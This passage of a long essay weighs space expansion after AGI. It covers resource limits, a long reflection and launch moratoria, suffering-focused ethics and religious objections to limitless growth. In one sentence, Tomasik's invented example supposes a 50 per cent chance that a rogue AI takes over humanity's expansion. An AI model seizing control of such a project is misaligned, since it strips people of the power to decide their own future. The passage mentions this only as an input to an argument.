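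Competition makes this worse because it rewards whoever deliberates least. Suppose that after AGI, robots in space use solar power to build more robots and solar panels, and this industry doubles every year. A country that pauses for four years to think will be one-sixteenth the size of a rival that started at the same time and kept going. At 3.5 per cent growth, the same pause would leave the rival only 15 per cent larger. The faster AI makes growth, the more a country loses by stopping to think. A large enough lead might let the winner keep everyone else out.

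### The one-eighth rule

When Jeff Bezos presented his company's lunar lander in 2019, he said that if we move into the solar system, "for all practical purposes, we have unlimited resources". Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* contrasts this with a calculation by the astronomer Martin Elvis, who found that the asteroid belt's metals would last 400 years rather than the roughly 10,000 he had hoped for.

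Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that humanity use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential. Their main example is iron, of which the asteroid belt contains roughly 10¹⁸ tonnes. One-eighth of that is over a million times the world's known reserves, but a million is only about 20 doublings. If use grows by 3.5 per cent a year, roughly the historical rate for iron, it doubles every 20 years. People would reach the one-eighth limit after about 400 years, and three more doublings would exhaust the supply 60 years later.

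Expanding beyond the asteroid belt would gain little time. Elvis and Milligan estimate that the icy bodies beyond Neptune, with perhaps ten times the belt's resources, would add about 60 years, and that the comets of the far more distant Oort cloud would add about 80 more.

The rule gives people three doublings to change to an economy that needs no new materials. It also lets governments agree on a limit before companies have fortunes at stake. It leaves seven-eighths of the material untouched but gives up only the last 60 of about 460 years of growth. Later generations could relax the limit, but they could not restore asteroids that had already been mined.

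Elvis and Milligan would allow more use in one place in return for less elsewhere. They would also drop the rule if growth stopped being exponential or people found a reliable way to slow it. A lower limit would give more warning, but small errors in the estimated growth rate would produce large errors in the forecast. The NASA engineer Mark Lupisella thinks it is too early for any numerical limit. Scientific American also cites the nineteenth-century forecast that horse manure would bury London's streets. Cars made that forecast irrelevant, and new materials could do the same for iron, although substitutes would run out too if their use kept doubling.

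The warning time depends on the growth rate, which is a more serious difficulty. The table assumes that people start by taking 2.2 billion tonnes of iron a year from the belt, about as much ore as mines on Earth produced in 2016.

| Growth in use | Years until people have used one-eighth | Further years until nothing is left |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | 420 | 60 |
| 10% a year | 160 | 22 |
| 30% a year | 63 | 8 |
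| 100% a year | 25 | 3 |

If use of the asteroid belt's iron doubled every year, a government that wanted 60 years' warning before the iron ran out would have to stop use at 1/2⁶⁰ of the supply, which is less than one tonne. After AGI, a limit on the growth rate might therefore be more useful than a limit on total use.

### Waiting before leaving

Ord and MacAskill propose a long reflection, in which a society that is already safe from catastrophe works out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, cites a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford that suggests it could last "perhaps tens of thousands of years" and names spreading to the stars as a decision that might justify the wait. Other proposed lengths range from centuries to a million years. *For A Deep Reflection* supports the idea with the example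 of past societies, many of which would have taken slavery with them if they had been able to settle space. We may be making moral errors that are just as bad.

The best-known objection is that waiting wastes resources. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support. If machines around each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay would then mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second. Even if only ten billion biological humans could live around each star, each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

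These figures give less reason to hurry than they seem to, because the future that a delay might protect is just as large. Bostrom himself concluded that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) estimates that each year of delay loses about one five-billionth of what humanity could achieve, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021) examines these limits in more detail in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

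Ord estimates that waiting 10,000 years would lose 0.0002 per cent of the total, and waiting a million years 0.02 per cent. Even if each year of delay lost a billionth of the total, a million years would lose only 0.1 per cent. A delay that long would be worthwhile if it made the eventual outcome even slightly better on average.

Waiting has two other, much larger drawbacks. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now should put more weight on speed, as Bostrom points out, because those people might die before they could benefit. Humanity could also go extinct while it waits. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and settlement would eliminate it, waiting 1,000 years means a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction. Ord therefore wants humanity to reduce such risks to a very low level before the long reflection begins.

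### Enforcing the wait

If one country waits while others launch, its delay changes only who settles space. 80,000 Hours doubts that long delays are feasible, since they could require agreement among many countries and companies with strong reasons to expand.

In the +40/−60 example, settling at once is worth −10 on average. Waiting is worth 15 if everyone keeps to a moratorium and like-minded people then decide, but −15 if someone breaks it and settles space whatever the news. Waiting is therefore better than launching first if the chance that everyone complies is above about 17 per cent. If a rival's settlement would be worth 20 less than yours, whether the news is good or bad, waiting is worth −35 when the rival breaks the moratorium, and the chance of compliance has to be above 50 per cent. The case for launching first thus depends heavily on how much worse the rival's settlement would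 be, which every competitor is likely to overestimate.

MacAskill lists several alternatives to a permanent ban: temporary prohibitions, rules that require many countries to approve a claim, and agreements that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. 80,000 Hours suggests that countries may find it easier to agree about other star systems than about asteroid mining, because they care little about gains so far in the future, but it admits that this may prove wrong in practice.

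Enforcing a long reflection creates the opposite danger, that it never ends. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that the many small choices of ordinary life add up to irreversible changes over decades. Preventing such changes for centuries would require something like a world government, far more intrusive than the coordination needed to prevent a nuclear war. People would grow used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Goldstein and Salib add that an economy growing 3 per cent a year becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect before such a change would have to block even modest growth.

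These objections are strong against freezing a whole society but weaker against delaying interstellar launches. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, as much as humanity now uses in 13 minutes. Nobody could easily hide such a launch today. But a civilisation that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would produce that much energy in less than a ten-millionth of a second, and inspectors might never notice a launch. A moratorium on launches would therefore still have to regulate some growth, especially the construction of very large power sources in space.

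The moratorium could also expire unless most countries voted to renew it, so that a small group could not extend it alone. But it might then lapse during a quarrel and set off the race it was meant to prevent.

Goldstein and Salib also consider an AI that does millions of years' worth of reflection in an hour. This would avoid most of what is lost by delaying, but people would still have to decide whether to accept its conclusions. If they had to obey, the AI's designers might be making the irreversible choice. If the AI could only try to persuade them, people might still argue for decades afterward.

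### Sorting steps by reversibility

"Going into space" covers steps that differ greatly in how far people can undo them. How reversible a step is depends on how long an order to stop would take to arrive, whether anyone would obey it, whether the project spreads without further decisions, and what it destroys. The table lists the steps roughly from most to least reversible.

| Step | Can people call it off? | What they may be unable to restore | What to settle beforehand |
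|---|---|---|---|
| A Moon base that relies on supplies from Earth | Yes, and the crew can be home in days | Undisturbed sites | Who may use which sites |
| Asteroid mining under licences that expire | Yes, though the companies will resist | The asteroids | A cap on total use or on its growth |
| A self-sufficient town on Mars | Only by forcing people out of their homes | A Mars free of life from Earth | Parks, and laws that the residents can change |
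| Self-copying factories around the Sun | Only while someone can still shut them down | The balance of power between countries | Joint control and inspection |
| Self-copying interstellar probes | Almost certainly not | The chance to decide together what happens wherever they go | The values they carry, and whether to send them at all |

Going farther into space doesn't necessarily close more options. Nobody can retrieve a small scientific probe on its way to another star, but it leaves almost every option open if it can't copy itself. A Moon base can be less reversible than it looks. 80,000 Hours warns that a race to build the first permanent structures there could establish uncooperative habits that last long into the future.

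Governments can also make a step more reversible before they take it. For example, they could require self-copying factories to stop copying themselves unless inspectors renew their permission every month. They could then test this shutdown on the Moon before allowing any such factory near the Sun. No comparable test would ensure that interstellar probes could be recalled safely, so launching them should require much broader agreement and a much longer wait than building a Moon base.

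## Counting suffering as civilisation grows

Settling other star systems could multiply the number of beings who ever live. The charter's sixth premise is that more beings and greater scale are not bad in themselves. People with suffering-focused views, who put preventing suffering first, reject this premise. In their view, a civilisation can become happier on average and still become worse, because more of its members are in agony.

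### How much weight suffering should have

Suffering-focused views vary widely, as Knutsson and Vinding explain in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (2024). Strong negative utilitarians think only reducing suffering matters. Weak negative utilitarians also give weight to happiness but think reducing suffering is generally more important. Others combine a duty to reduce suffering with further duties, such as respecting rights, and so rule out some ways of reducing it.

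Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism is the view that some lives contain so much suffering that no amount of happiness in other lives can make up for them. According to *Summary: The weight of suffering*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen shows that this view follows from a few plausible premises, explores its disturbing implications and looks for ways to reject it.

Magnus Vinding defends a similar threshold in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020). He thinks our highest priority should be to prevent suffering that the victim finds unbearable and believes nothing good could outweigh. One of his examples is Dax Cowart. In 1973 a gas explosion severely burned two-thirds of Cowart's skin, and doctors treated him for 14 months even though he repeatedly asked to die. He later earned a law degree, married and considered his life happy, but he still wished he had died rather than gone through the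 treatment.

Other survivors of terrible injuries may judge differently, so Vinding has to explain why Cowart's judgment should count for more than theirs. He answers that when people disagree about whether happiness can outweigh such suffering, we should side with those who are worst off. Someone who doesn't accept that principle could agree with everything about Cowart's case and still reject the threshold.

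Lukas Gloor, who also criticised the option value argument, poses a choice in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). You can die painlessly now, or endure a week of the worst possible torture and then enjoy forty years of bliss in a virtual world. Forty years is about 2,090 weeks, so anyone who accepts the torture is treating a week of it as at most about 2,090 times as bad as a week of bliss is good. Some people would accept and others would refuse. Gloor adds that accepting the trade for yourself doesn't show that you may make it for others, since a victim might get none of the bliss.

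Knutsson and Vinding go further and doubt that anything has positive value in itself. They think a life can't be better than flawless, and they see nothing missing from empty space. They admit that this is controversial and don't base their other views on it.

### Making people happy or making happy people

Many people who reject any threshold still think it is bad to create a miserable being but not bad to fail to create a happy one. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this asymmetry in a slogan: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

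Gloor supports the asymmetry with an example of two planets. On one, a traveller could give 1,000 miserable beings the means to live happily. On the other, which is empty, the traveller could create a million happy beings. Many people would help the 1,000 miserable beings first.

The asymmetry can seem inconsistent, because if nobody loses by never existing, nobody gains by it either, even if their life would have been miserable. Knutsson and Vinding reply that creating a miserable being produces a victim, whereas failing to create a happy one harms nobody. Critics can answer that a happy being, once it exists, has reason to be glad, and ask why its gladness should count for less than the victim's complaint.

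### A larger world with a lower rate of suffering

Suppose a world has 10 billion beings and 1 per cent of them, or 100 million, are in extreme suffering. Its civilisation then grows a million times larger and cuts the rate a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent. It now has 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) members, and a trillion of them are in extreme suffering, 10,000 times as many as before. To keep the number at 100 million, the civilisation would have to cut the rate to one in 100 million.

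Suppose also that a good life counts +1 and a life of extreme suffering counts −w. The smaller world is then worth 9.9 × 10⁹ − 10⁸w, and the larger one 9.999 × 10¹⁵ − 10¹²w. The larger world is better only if w is below about 10,000. The table gives approximate totals for three weights.

| Weight of a suffering life (w) | Smaller world | Larger world |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +8.9 billion | +10,000 trillion |
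| 1,000 | −90 billion | +9,000 trillion |
| 100,000 | −10 trillion | −90,000 trillion |

Growth turns a bad world into a good one at a weight of 1,000, but makes it about 9,000 times worse at a weight of 100,000.

For any very large expansion, the break-even weight is roughly the number of good lives per life of extreme suffering. Vinding imagines a future with 10³² people, 99.999999 per cent of them extremely happy. The break-even weight would be about 100 million, but 10²⁴ people would still suffer, far more than the Earth could hold.

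For someone who accepts a threshold, no finite w is high enough, so the larger world is always worse. Under the asymmetry, new happy lives count for nothing, so the additional victims make the larger world worse even if w is only 1.

No experiment can measure w, because it is a judgement about how much one being's happiness should count against another's agony. A government that calls growth good for everyone, whatever their values, has therefore assumed a limit on w without defending it.

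### How scale could bring suffering

The example assumed that the rate of suffering would fall as civilisation grew. Brian Tomasik, who coined the term "suffering-focused ethics", doubts this. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated 2019), he gives about a 70 per cent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. This is a rough personal estimate, and it doesn't count happiness.

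Settlers could spread animals by making other planets habitable, or by sending out capsules of microbes that might eventually evolve into animals. Most small animals on Earth die young, often painfully, but nobody knows how much an insect feels. The answer can determine whether expanding into space does more good than harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future that extends today's mix of humans and animals into space. It came out good when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, and bad when they used the square root of that number. An insect with 100,000 neurons counts for about 1/860,000 of a human by the first method and about 1/930 by the second.

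Sentient software could far outnumber animals, because a thousandth of the Sun's output would supply over two million times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Scientists might simulate evolution, including all the animals that starve or get eaten, and military planners might simulate wars in detail. AI systems might also rely on what Tomasik calls suffering subroutines, which are components that learn through something like pain. But no agreed test can show whether a program feels anything, and engineers might find ways to build useful software that doesn't suffer.

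Conflict is a third mechanism, and Torres made the best-known argument for this mechanism in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*. Torres explains in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that the colonists Deudney feared would grow apart could become separate species that barely understood one another. Each species would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would see its weapons as a threat. No police force could arrive in time to keep the peace, because a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to reach the star Gliese 581, about 20 light years away.

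Torres thinks deterrence would probably fail too, because a civilisation with a huge number of possible enemies might not know which one had attacked it. Bostrom had counted every second of delay in settling space as an enormous loss, but Torres concludes, in a line quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), that "the longer the delay, the better".

The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression comes from natural selection, so descendants who no longer evolve that way may lose it. He also points out, correctly, that Torres's argument about distance doesn't apply within the solar system. His point about aggression is weaker, because even peaceful civilisations might arm out of fear. A different problem for Torres is that war doesn't always cause more suffering than peace. A weapon that destroyed a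 civilisation instantly might cause less suffering than a stable tyranny.

The fourth mechanism is deliberate cruelty, which is not speculative, since torturers have existed in many societies. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are probably right that few future agents will want suffering for its own sake, but even a rare aim could have a huge effect on a large civilisation. If one in a million of the larger world's inhabitants lived under sadistic rulers, that would be 10 billion beings, as many as the whole population of the smaller world.

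### Waiting for safeguards that work

In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), the philosopher Caleb Peppiatt turns such risks into an argument for delay. He thinks nobody should take a step now if it meets four conditions:

- it is effectively irreversible
- it carries a real risk of catastrophe, even if nobody can say how bad the catastrophe would be
- nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe yet
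- people can postpone the step without giving up comparable benefits

According to Peppiatt, seeding life in distant star systems, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and launching self-copying probes all meet these conditions. He would delay them until people have shown that safeguards against suffering work. He does not rule out settlement within the solar system, which he thinks may be easier to govern.

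People can accept this argument without agreeing on w if they regard a trillion beings in extreme suffering as a catastrophe. The condition about postponement is the easiest to dispute. Ord estimates that a delay gives up very little of what humanity could achieve, but a rival might launch first, or humanity might die out while it waits. The solar system may also be less safe than Peppiatt hopes, because computers around the Sun could run enormous numbers of minds. He lists creating vast digital populations among the irreversible steps, so his exemption for the solar system presumably has limits.

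### Risk aversion and a shorter future

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches a more alarming result without giving suffering extra weight. His paper *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) challenges longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure and improve the long-term future. Longtermists usually choose whatever has the highest expected value, but many people are more cautious. A birdwatcher might reasonably prefer a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species to one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

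In Pettigrew's model, humanity might survive for a billion years with 10 billion people alive at any time. This future is worth 10¹⁹ if nearly all of them are extremely happy and −10¹⁹ if nearly all are miserable. He gives the happy future a probability of one in 100,000 and the miserable one a probability of one in 10 million. Their combined ordinary expected value is 10¹⁴ − 10¹², or 99 trillion, which makes preventing extinction extremely valuable.

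Pettigrew next applies the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets cautious people give more weight to bad outcomes. It replaces the probability p of doing at least a certain amount well with a function such as p^1.5. The weight of the happy future falls to about one in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable one rises to about 1.5 in 10 million. Together they now contribute 0.3 trillion − 1.5 trillion = −1.2 trillion. A cautious donor should then prefer an imaginary charity that works for a painless end to humanity over one that prevents extinction. This degree of caution is not extreme, as it would lead the birdwatcher to prefer a guaranteed 36 species to an even chance of 100 or none.

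Pettigrew extends the argument to people who don't mind risk. In one example, a climber leads a group roped together on a dangerous mountain. Five of the eight would want to go on and three would want to turn back, but she has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because anyone who might seriously harm others should give extra weight to the cautious among them. Donors who affect everyone's future would then have to be cautious too.

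He offers this as a challenge to longtermism, but says he doesn't know what to conclude from it and doesn't want anyone to change their giving because of it. The result could reverse if art and knowledge made the happy future more than about two and a half times as good without making the miserable one any worse.

The invented probabilities matter just as much. If the chance of the miserable future were one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, the two futures would contribute about +0.17 trillion, and the same cautious donor would support survival. Nobody can estimate such chances accurately enough to choose between the two.

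### Replies in favour of expansion

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument that later agents will aim at good far more often than at harm is strong if happiness and suffering have similar weights. It is weaker if w is high, because much suffering is a by-product of other aims. Their own example is factory farming, which people developed to get meat, not to hurt animals.

A larger civilisation could also relieve suffering elsewhere. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for expeditions to help suffering animals on other planets. Tomasik objects that nobody has found such animals, that they might not be sentient, and that environmentalists might insist on leaving them alone. He adds that even if every planet had them, life on planets would use only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that used much more of that energy could easily create more suffering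 than it relieved. The case for rescue is better on Earth, where wild animals would go on suffering if humans died out, as Ćirković points out.

Tomasik also uses invented figures to test the argument that crueller aliens might settle space if we don't. In his example, settlement by our descendants is worth −0.5 if they are humane, and settlement by aliens is worth −1. If our descendants were sure to stay humane, expanding would be better than staying put if the chance of aliens settling space was above 50 per cent. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that a rogue AI or some other uncaring force takes over our expansion, with a result of −1, expanding is worth −0.75 on average. For expanding to be better, the chance of aliens would then have to be above 75 per cent, and Tomasik doubts that anyone can justify an estimate that high.

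### Whether an empty world is best

Strong negative utilitarianism seems to imply that an empty world is best, since nobody in it suffers. The philosopher Ninian Smart raised this objection to Popper's emphasis on reducing misery in 1958, arguing that a ruler who could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would apparently have a duty to do so. Thomas Hurka, whom Knutsson and Vinding quote, considered a world of billions of ecstatically happy people in which one person briefly has a toothache. He called it absurd that strong negative utilitarians would have to prefer creating nothing to creating that world.

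Knutsson and Vinding reply that Smart's kind of objection applies only to people who judge an act solely by how much suffering results. Someone who also believes in rights, or thinks death harms its victims, can condemn the ruler. They add that ordinary utilitarians have a similar problem, since they would have to approve of killing everyone, even painfully, if much happier beings would replace them.

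The appeal to rights is a good answer to the objection about killing, but it doesn't explain what would be bad about a happy population peacefully choosing to have no children, or about a happy world never existing. Defenders of the strongest views have to accept that neither would be bad in itself, which many people will find hard to believe. The comparison with ordinary utilitarians shows only that a rival theory has a similar problem.

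### The case for cooperation

These writers firmly reject violence. Vinding recommends strict non-aggression, partly because hostility drives away people who might otherwise come to care about suffering. He also cites Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which the most successful strategy was to cooperate first and retaliate only when the other side stopped cooperating. These arguments rest on consequences, so they don't show that violence would be wrong regardless of what it achieved. Defenders who also believe in rights can say that it would be wrong even then.

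Tomasik expects attempts to stop space settlement to fail, because the people who keep developing the technology will end up with most of the power. He would accept settlement in return for stronger safeguards, such as agreements not to spread wildlife or run simulations that contain suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that total opposition has a 1 per cent chance of preventing all the suffering that settlement would cause, while a bargain has a 50 per cent chance of preventing 40 per cent of it. On average, opposition would prevent 1 per cent of the suffering and the bargain 20 per cent.

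Such a bargain could appeal to people who disagree about w. Suppose that safeguards made the larger world 1 per cent smaller but cut its rate of extreme suffering another hundredfold, to one in a million. Anyone whose w is above about 100 would prefer the larger world with the safeguards. The safeguards would also raise the weight at which the larger world stops being better than the smaller one from about 10,000 to about a million. Someone who accepts a threshold would still prefer the smaller world, because it would have 100 million beings in extreme suffering and the larger one would have about 10 billion. But if expansion was going to happen anyway, that person would have the strongest reason to want the safeguards.

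## Weighing religious objections to limitless growth

Many religious critics would object to limitless growth even if it caused no suffering at all. Their objections often run together, but there are three distinct ones:

- Hubris: people claim a place in the world that isn't theirs.
- Disordered desire: people want more without end.
- The technocratic paradigm: people let efficiency decide what counts.

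A frugal community that redesigned its children to live forever might be guilty of hubris without greed. A man who fills his house with shoes is greedy, but he isn't trying to take God's place. A hospital manager who judges nurses only by how many patients they see in an hour may want nothing for herself.

Each objection applies to a different part of the charter. The charge of hubris applies mainly to settling the stars and remaking human nature, and the charge of disordered desire applies to raising output as fast as possible. The critique of the technocratic paradigm gives reason to doubt the premise that wealth and power serve every aim.

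### Letting efficiency decide

In his encyclical *Laudato Si*, a letter of papal teaching, Pope Francis (2015) described a habit of treating the whole world as raw material to master. He argued that people once used technology mostly to work with what nature allowed, but now try to extract everything they can. He thought this made it easy to believe in unlimited growth, a belief he said rested on a lie about how much the Earth can supply.

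Physics supports Pope Francis's claim that the earth's resources are finite, but his main complaint would still apply if we had unlimited clean energy. He argues that people assume every increase in power is progress, although their sense of responsibility has not grown along with their technology. "We have too many means and only a few insubstantial ends," he wrote in *Laudato Si'*. Someone who keeps adding options while putting off deciding what they are for is doing much what he describes.

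Francis also denied that technology is neutral. Tools shape how people live, so a decision that looks purely technical is often a decision about what kind of society to build. For example, the potter lost her bus because everyone else bought cars.

He was also suspicious of fixing problems one at a time. A city government might treat smog with filters, congestion with wider roads and noise with thicker windows, and never ask why the city has so many cars. Popper could answer that reformers who change everything at once can't tell which change worked. Both points seem right. It is useful to know that several problems share a cause, but a government can't tell from that alone which remedy will succeed.

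Francis was more moderate on growth than his reputation suggests. He said nobody was proposing a return to the Stone Age, and he accepted "decreased growth in some parts of the world" so that other places could have the resources to grow. Rich countries produce well over $60 trillion a year, so one year's growth at 2 per cent adds more than $1.2 trillion, enough to cover $3 a day for everyone in extreme poverty. But if rich countries forgo that growth, the extra goods are never produced and can't go to anyone. Slower growth does leave more ore, timber and room for emissions, but it helps poor people only where they lack those things, or where governments also transfer money.

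The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) applies this teaching to AI. It praises technology for remedying "countless evils" and calls technological progress part of God's plan, but warns that AI could strengthen the belief that technology alone can solve every problem. It judges progress by whether people are becoming more responsible and more open to others, especially the neediest. Neither Kelly's count of added choices nor Popper's count of miseries removed would measure this.

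The note also quotes the French novelist Georges Bernanos, who feared that more and more people would grow up wanting "only what machines can give". This is a problem for any planner who measures success by how well people's later tastes are satisfied. If machines shape those tastes and then satisfy them, the planner will count the result as a success, and nobody will complain about the options they have lost because they will no longer be able to want them.

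### Babel and Jerusalem

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), contrasts two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people with a single language and a single technology build a tower to heaven to make a name for themselves, and end up unable to understand one another. Nehemiah returns to Jerusalem after the Babylonian exile and finds its walls in ruins. He prays, inspects the damage, gives each family a section to rebuild and listens to their concerns.

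Both projects are ambitious, so Leo's concerns are about who takes part, whether their differences survive, and whether the builders think they can do without God, rather than about ambition itself. A nonreligious reader can share the first two, particularly since Leo connects them to private companies that now have more power to direct technology than many governments do. According to the Bible, Nehemiah's wall was also finished, after 52 days, whereas clause B names no point at which anyone could stop.

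Leo asks what goal humanity is moving towards. MacAskill answers that we don't know yet and should get into a good position to find out. A Christian thinks God has already revealed the goal, at least in outline, and so may see the delay as evasion.

The encyclical also warns that people can have more without being more, and it criticises unchecked growth. Transhumanism is the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of human nature. Leo replies that there is an authentic "more than human", but that it comes through grace, God's free gift. He and the transhumanists therefore agree that people can hope for more than ordinary life, but disagree about whether people can build it themselves.

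He welcomes technology that relieves suffering and says that technology has greatly improved living conditions. But the boundary between relieving suffering and pursuing endless life is awkward. A drug that slowed ageing would prevent a great deal of cancer and dementia, and might also let people live for centuries. One patient could take it as medicine and another in the hope of never dying, and a regulator couldn't tell the two uses apart by examining the drug.

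The Vatican warned in 2025 that anyone who turns to AI as a substitute for God commits idolatry and is really worshipping humanity. A believer who accepts this can still use AI to design vaccines, but can't look to it for the meaning of her life.

Even the story of Babel can be read as supporting expansion, at least across this planet. The twelfth-century French rabbi Rashbam pointed out that God had told people to fill the earth, and thought the builders sinned by refusing to spread out.

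### Knowing when to stop

Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel wrote in *The Sabbath* (1951) that to have more does not mean to be more. He thought people spend their time gaining power over things and should stop for one day a week. He wanted them to gain some independence from technology, not to give it up. In his view, the working week exists for the sake of the Sabbath, so he did not value the day as a way to recover strength for Monday.

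A day of rest limits work much more than it limits growth. If resting reduces an economy's output by a seventh and the economy then grows by 2 per cent a year, it reaches each level of wealth about eight years later. At 30 per cent growth, the delay is about seven months. The school of Shammai held that tools must rest on the Sabbath, but Jewish law follows the school of Hillel, which let people put cloth in a dye vat before the Sabbath and leave it there. A fully automated factory could presumably keep running too, so the Sabbath would restrain a fully automated economy only by changing what people want.

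Buddhist writers address desire directly. In *Buddhist Economics* (1966), the German-born British economist E. F. Schumacher argued that attachment to wealth, not wealth itself, stands in the way of liberation. He proposed that an economy should aim for the most wellbeing with the least consumption. Draped cloth, for example, can be as beautiful as complicated tailoring and takes less work. *E. F. Schumacher and the Making of Buddhist Economics, 1950–1973* traces the essay to his time in Burma.

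Schumacher's formula is incomplete as a rule. Suppose one family reaches a wellbeing of 8 by consuming 4 units, and another reaches 6 by consuming 2. The formula doesn't determine which is doing better. The Thai monk P. A. Payutto offered a clearer stopping point in his own book on Buddhist economics. He distinguished craving for pleasure from the desire for true wellbeing, and defined moderation as consuming the amount at which the two coincide. More consumption is therefore fine until it stops doing a person good. Under this rule, a poor family could consume much more, and nobody would have to be content with ignorance or bad character.

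Schumacher also objected to automation because he thought work develops people's abilities and makes them less self-centered by joining them with others in a common task. He wrote that employers would ideally like output without employees, and employees would like income without employment. AGI might give both groups what they want, but he would have counted this as a loss.

Llewellyn and Khalid (2024) present the Islamic case in *Al-Mizan* ("the balance"), a covenant that scholars prepared with the UN Environment Programme. They blame the environmental crisis on putting economic growth before care for the Earth. God alone is infinite, they write, and he created everything else within limits that people should accept gladly. The Prophet Muhammad called it excess to waste water while washing for prayer, even beside a flowing river, so his objection can't have been scarcity.

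The covenant also supports development in poor Muslim countries. Its sharpest economic claim is that lending at interest drives continual growth, which makes the present system contrary to Islam. It is doubtful that interest has this effect. If lenders spend the interest they receive, borrowers can earn it back without the economy growing. Tim Jackson and Peter Victor simulated an economy with interest-bearing debt in 2015 and found that it could settle into a stationary state. The older Islamic objection, that interest is unjust, may still hold.

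Religion Watch's *On/File* (2024) reports that the drafters consulted 300 institutions and hoped to produce an Islamic equivalent of *Laudato Si*, although no Muslim authority can speak for the whole faith as a pope can for Catholics. Chapra reaches similar conclusions from the aims of Islamic law. In *The Islamic Vision of Development in the Light of Maqasid al Shariah*, he argues that the law aims to protect the self, faith, intellect, posterity and wealth, which all contribute to wellbeing. He predicts that countries that pursue only wealth will grow faster for a while and then suffer from inequality, broken families and crime. Benjamin Friedman's history of growth and tolerance suggests nearly the opposite, so Chapra's prediction needs evidence that doesn't depend on faith.

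Orthodox Christians practise restraint through fasting. Those who keep all the fasts go without meat and dairy on roughly half the days of the year, and feast afterwards. Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople, the most senior Orthodox bishop, describes this discipline as learning to give as well as to go without.

Restraint of this kind has to be voluntary, which makes it hard to turn into policy. Pope Francis called a sober life liberating when people live it "freely and consciously", and forbidding someone to buy a second car does not teach them to want less. Francis also thought individual virtue would not be enough, and he supported penalties for environmental damage. Such penalties can be justified by the harm they prevent, whether or not they make anyone more virtuous.

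### Religious reasons to expand

In the first chapter of Genesis, God tells people to fill the earth and subdue it. Francis interpreted this command as a call for responsible stewardship, and pointed to the next chapter, where God puts people in a garden to till it and keep it. He thought prudent development was the best way to care for creation. Other believers put more weight on tilling. In the Cornwall Declaration (2000), a group of Christian and Jewish leaders complained that environmentalists see people mainly as consumers and polluters, when they are also producers and stewards. On a lifeless planet there may be little to keep, and a believer could see bringing life to it as a way of honouring the creator.

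Nikolai Fedorov, a devout librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow, went much further. He thought humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect everyone who had ever died, and to settle other planets to make room for them. By one estimate, about 117 billion people have been born and about 8 billion are alive, so resurrecting everyone would multiply the population more than fourteenfold. Population growth of 1 per cent a year would produce the same increase in about 270 years and then continue, whereas Fedorov's task would end once all the dead were alive again. He despised the usual idea of progress, in which each generation takes pride in surpassing the dead.

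The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that evolution was moving towards greater complexity and consciousness, and would finally converge on the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. In 1962 the Vatican warned that his works contained serious errors, but Francis cited him with approval in a footnote to *Laudato Si'*. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, holds that technology is one of the means God has given people to become like him. Its members believe God may give through what people build, so they see Leo's contrast between what people build and what God gives as false.

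These thinkers show that religion doesn't automatically favour limits. But they offer little support for open-ended growth, because each expects expansion to lead to a particular outcome. If Fedorov had become convinced that resurrection was impossible, he would have lost his main reason for going to other planets.

### What growth has done for the poor

Secular critics reply that growth has helped the poor far more than sermons against greed. The World Bank estimates that close to 800 million fewer people in China were in extreme poverty after four decades of rapid growth. Schumacher thought life in Burma involved much less strain than life in the United States. Burma is now several times poorer than Thailand, which is also mostly Buddhist but pursued growth, and people in Burma die nearly ten years younger. This comparison is a reason not to romanticise low consumption, though it is not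 a fair test of Schumacher's ideas, because military rule and civil wars did most of the damage.

Reviewing *Laudato Si'* in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus objected that Pope Francis overlooked how well markets can protect the environment when prices include the cost of pollution. A carbon price does give self-interested people a reason to pollute less, even if their values don't change.

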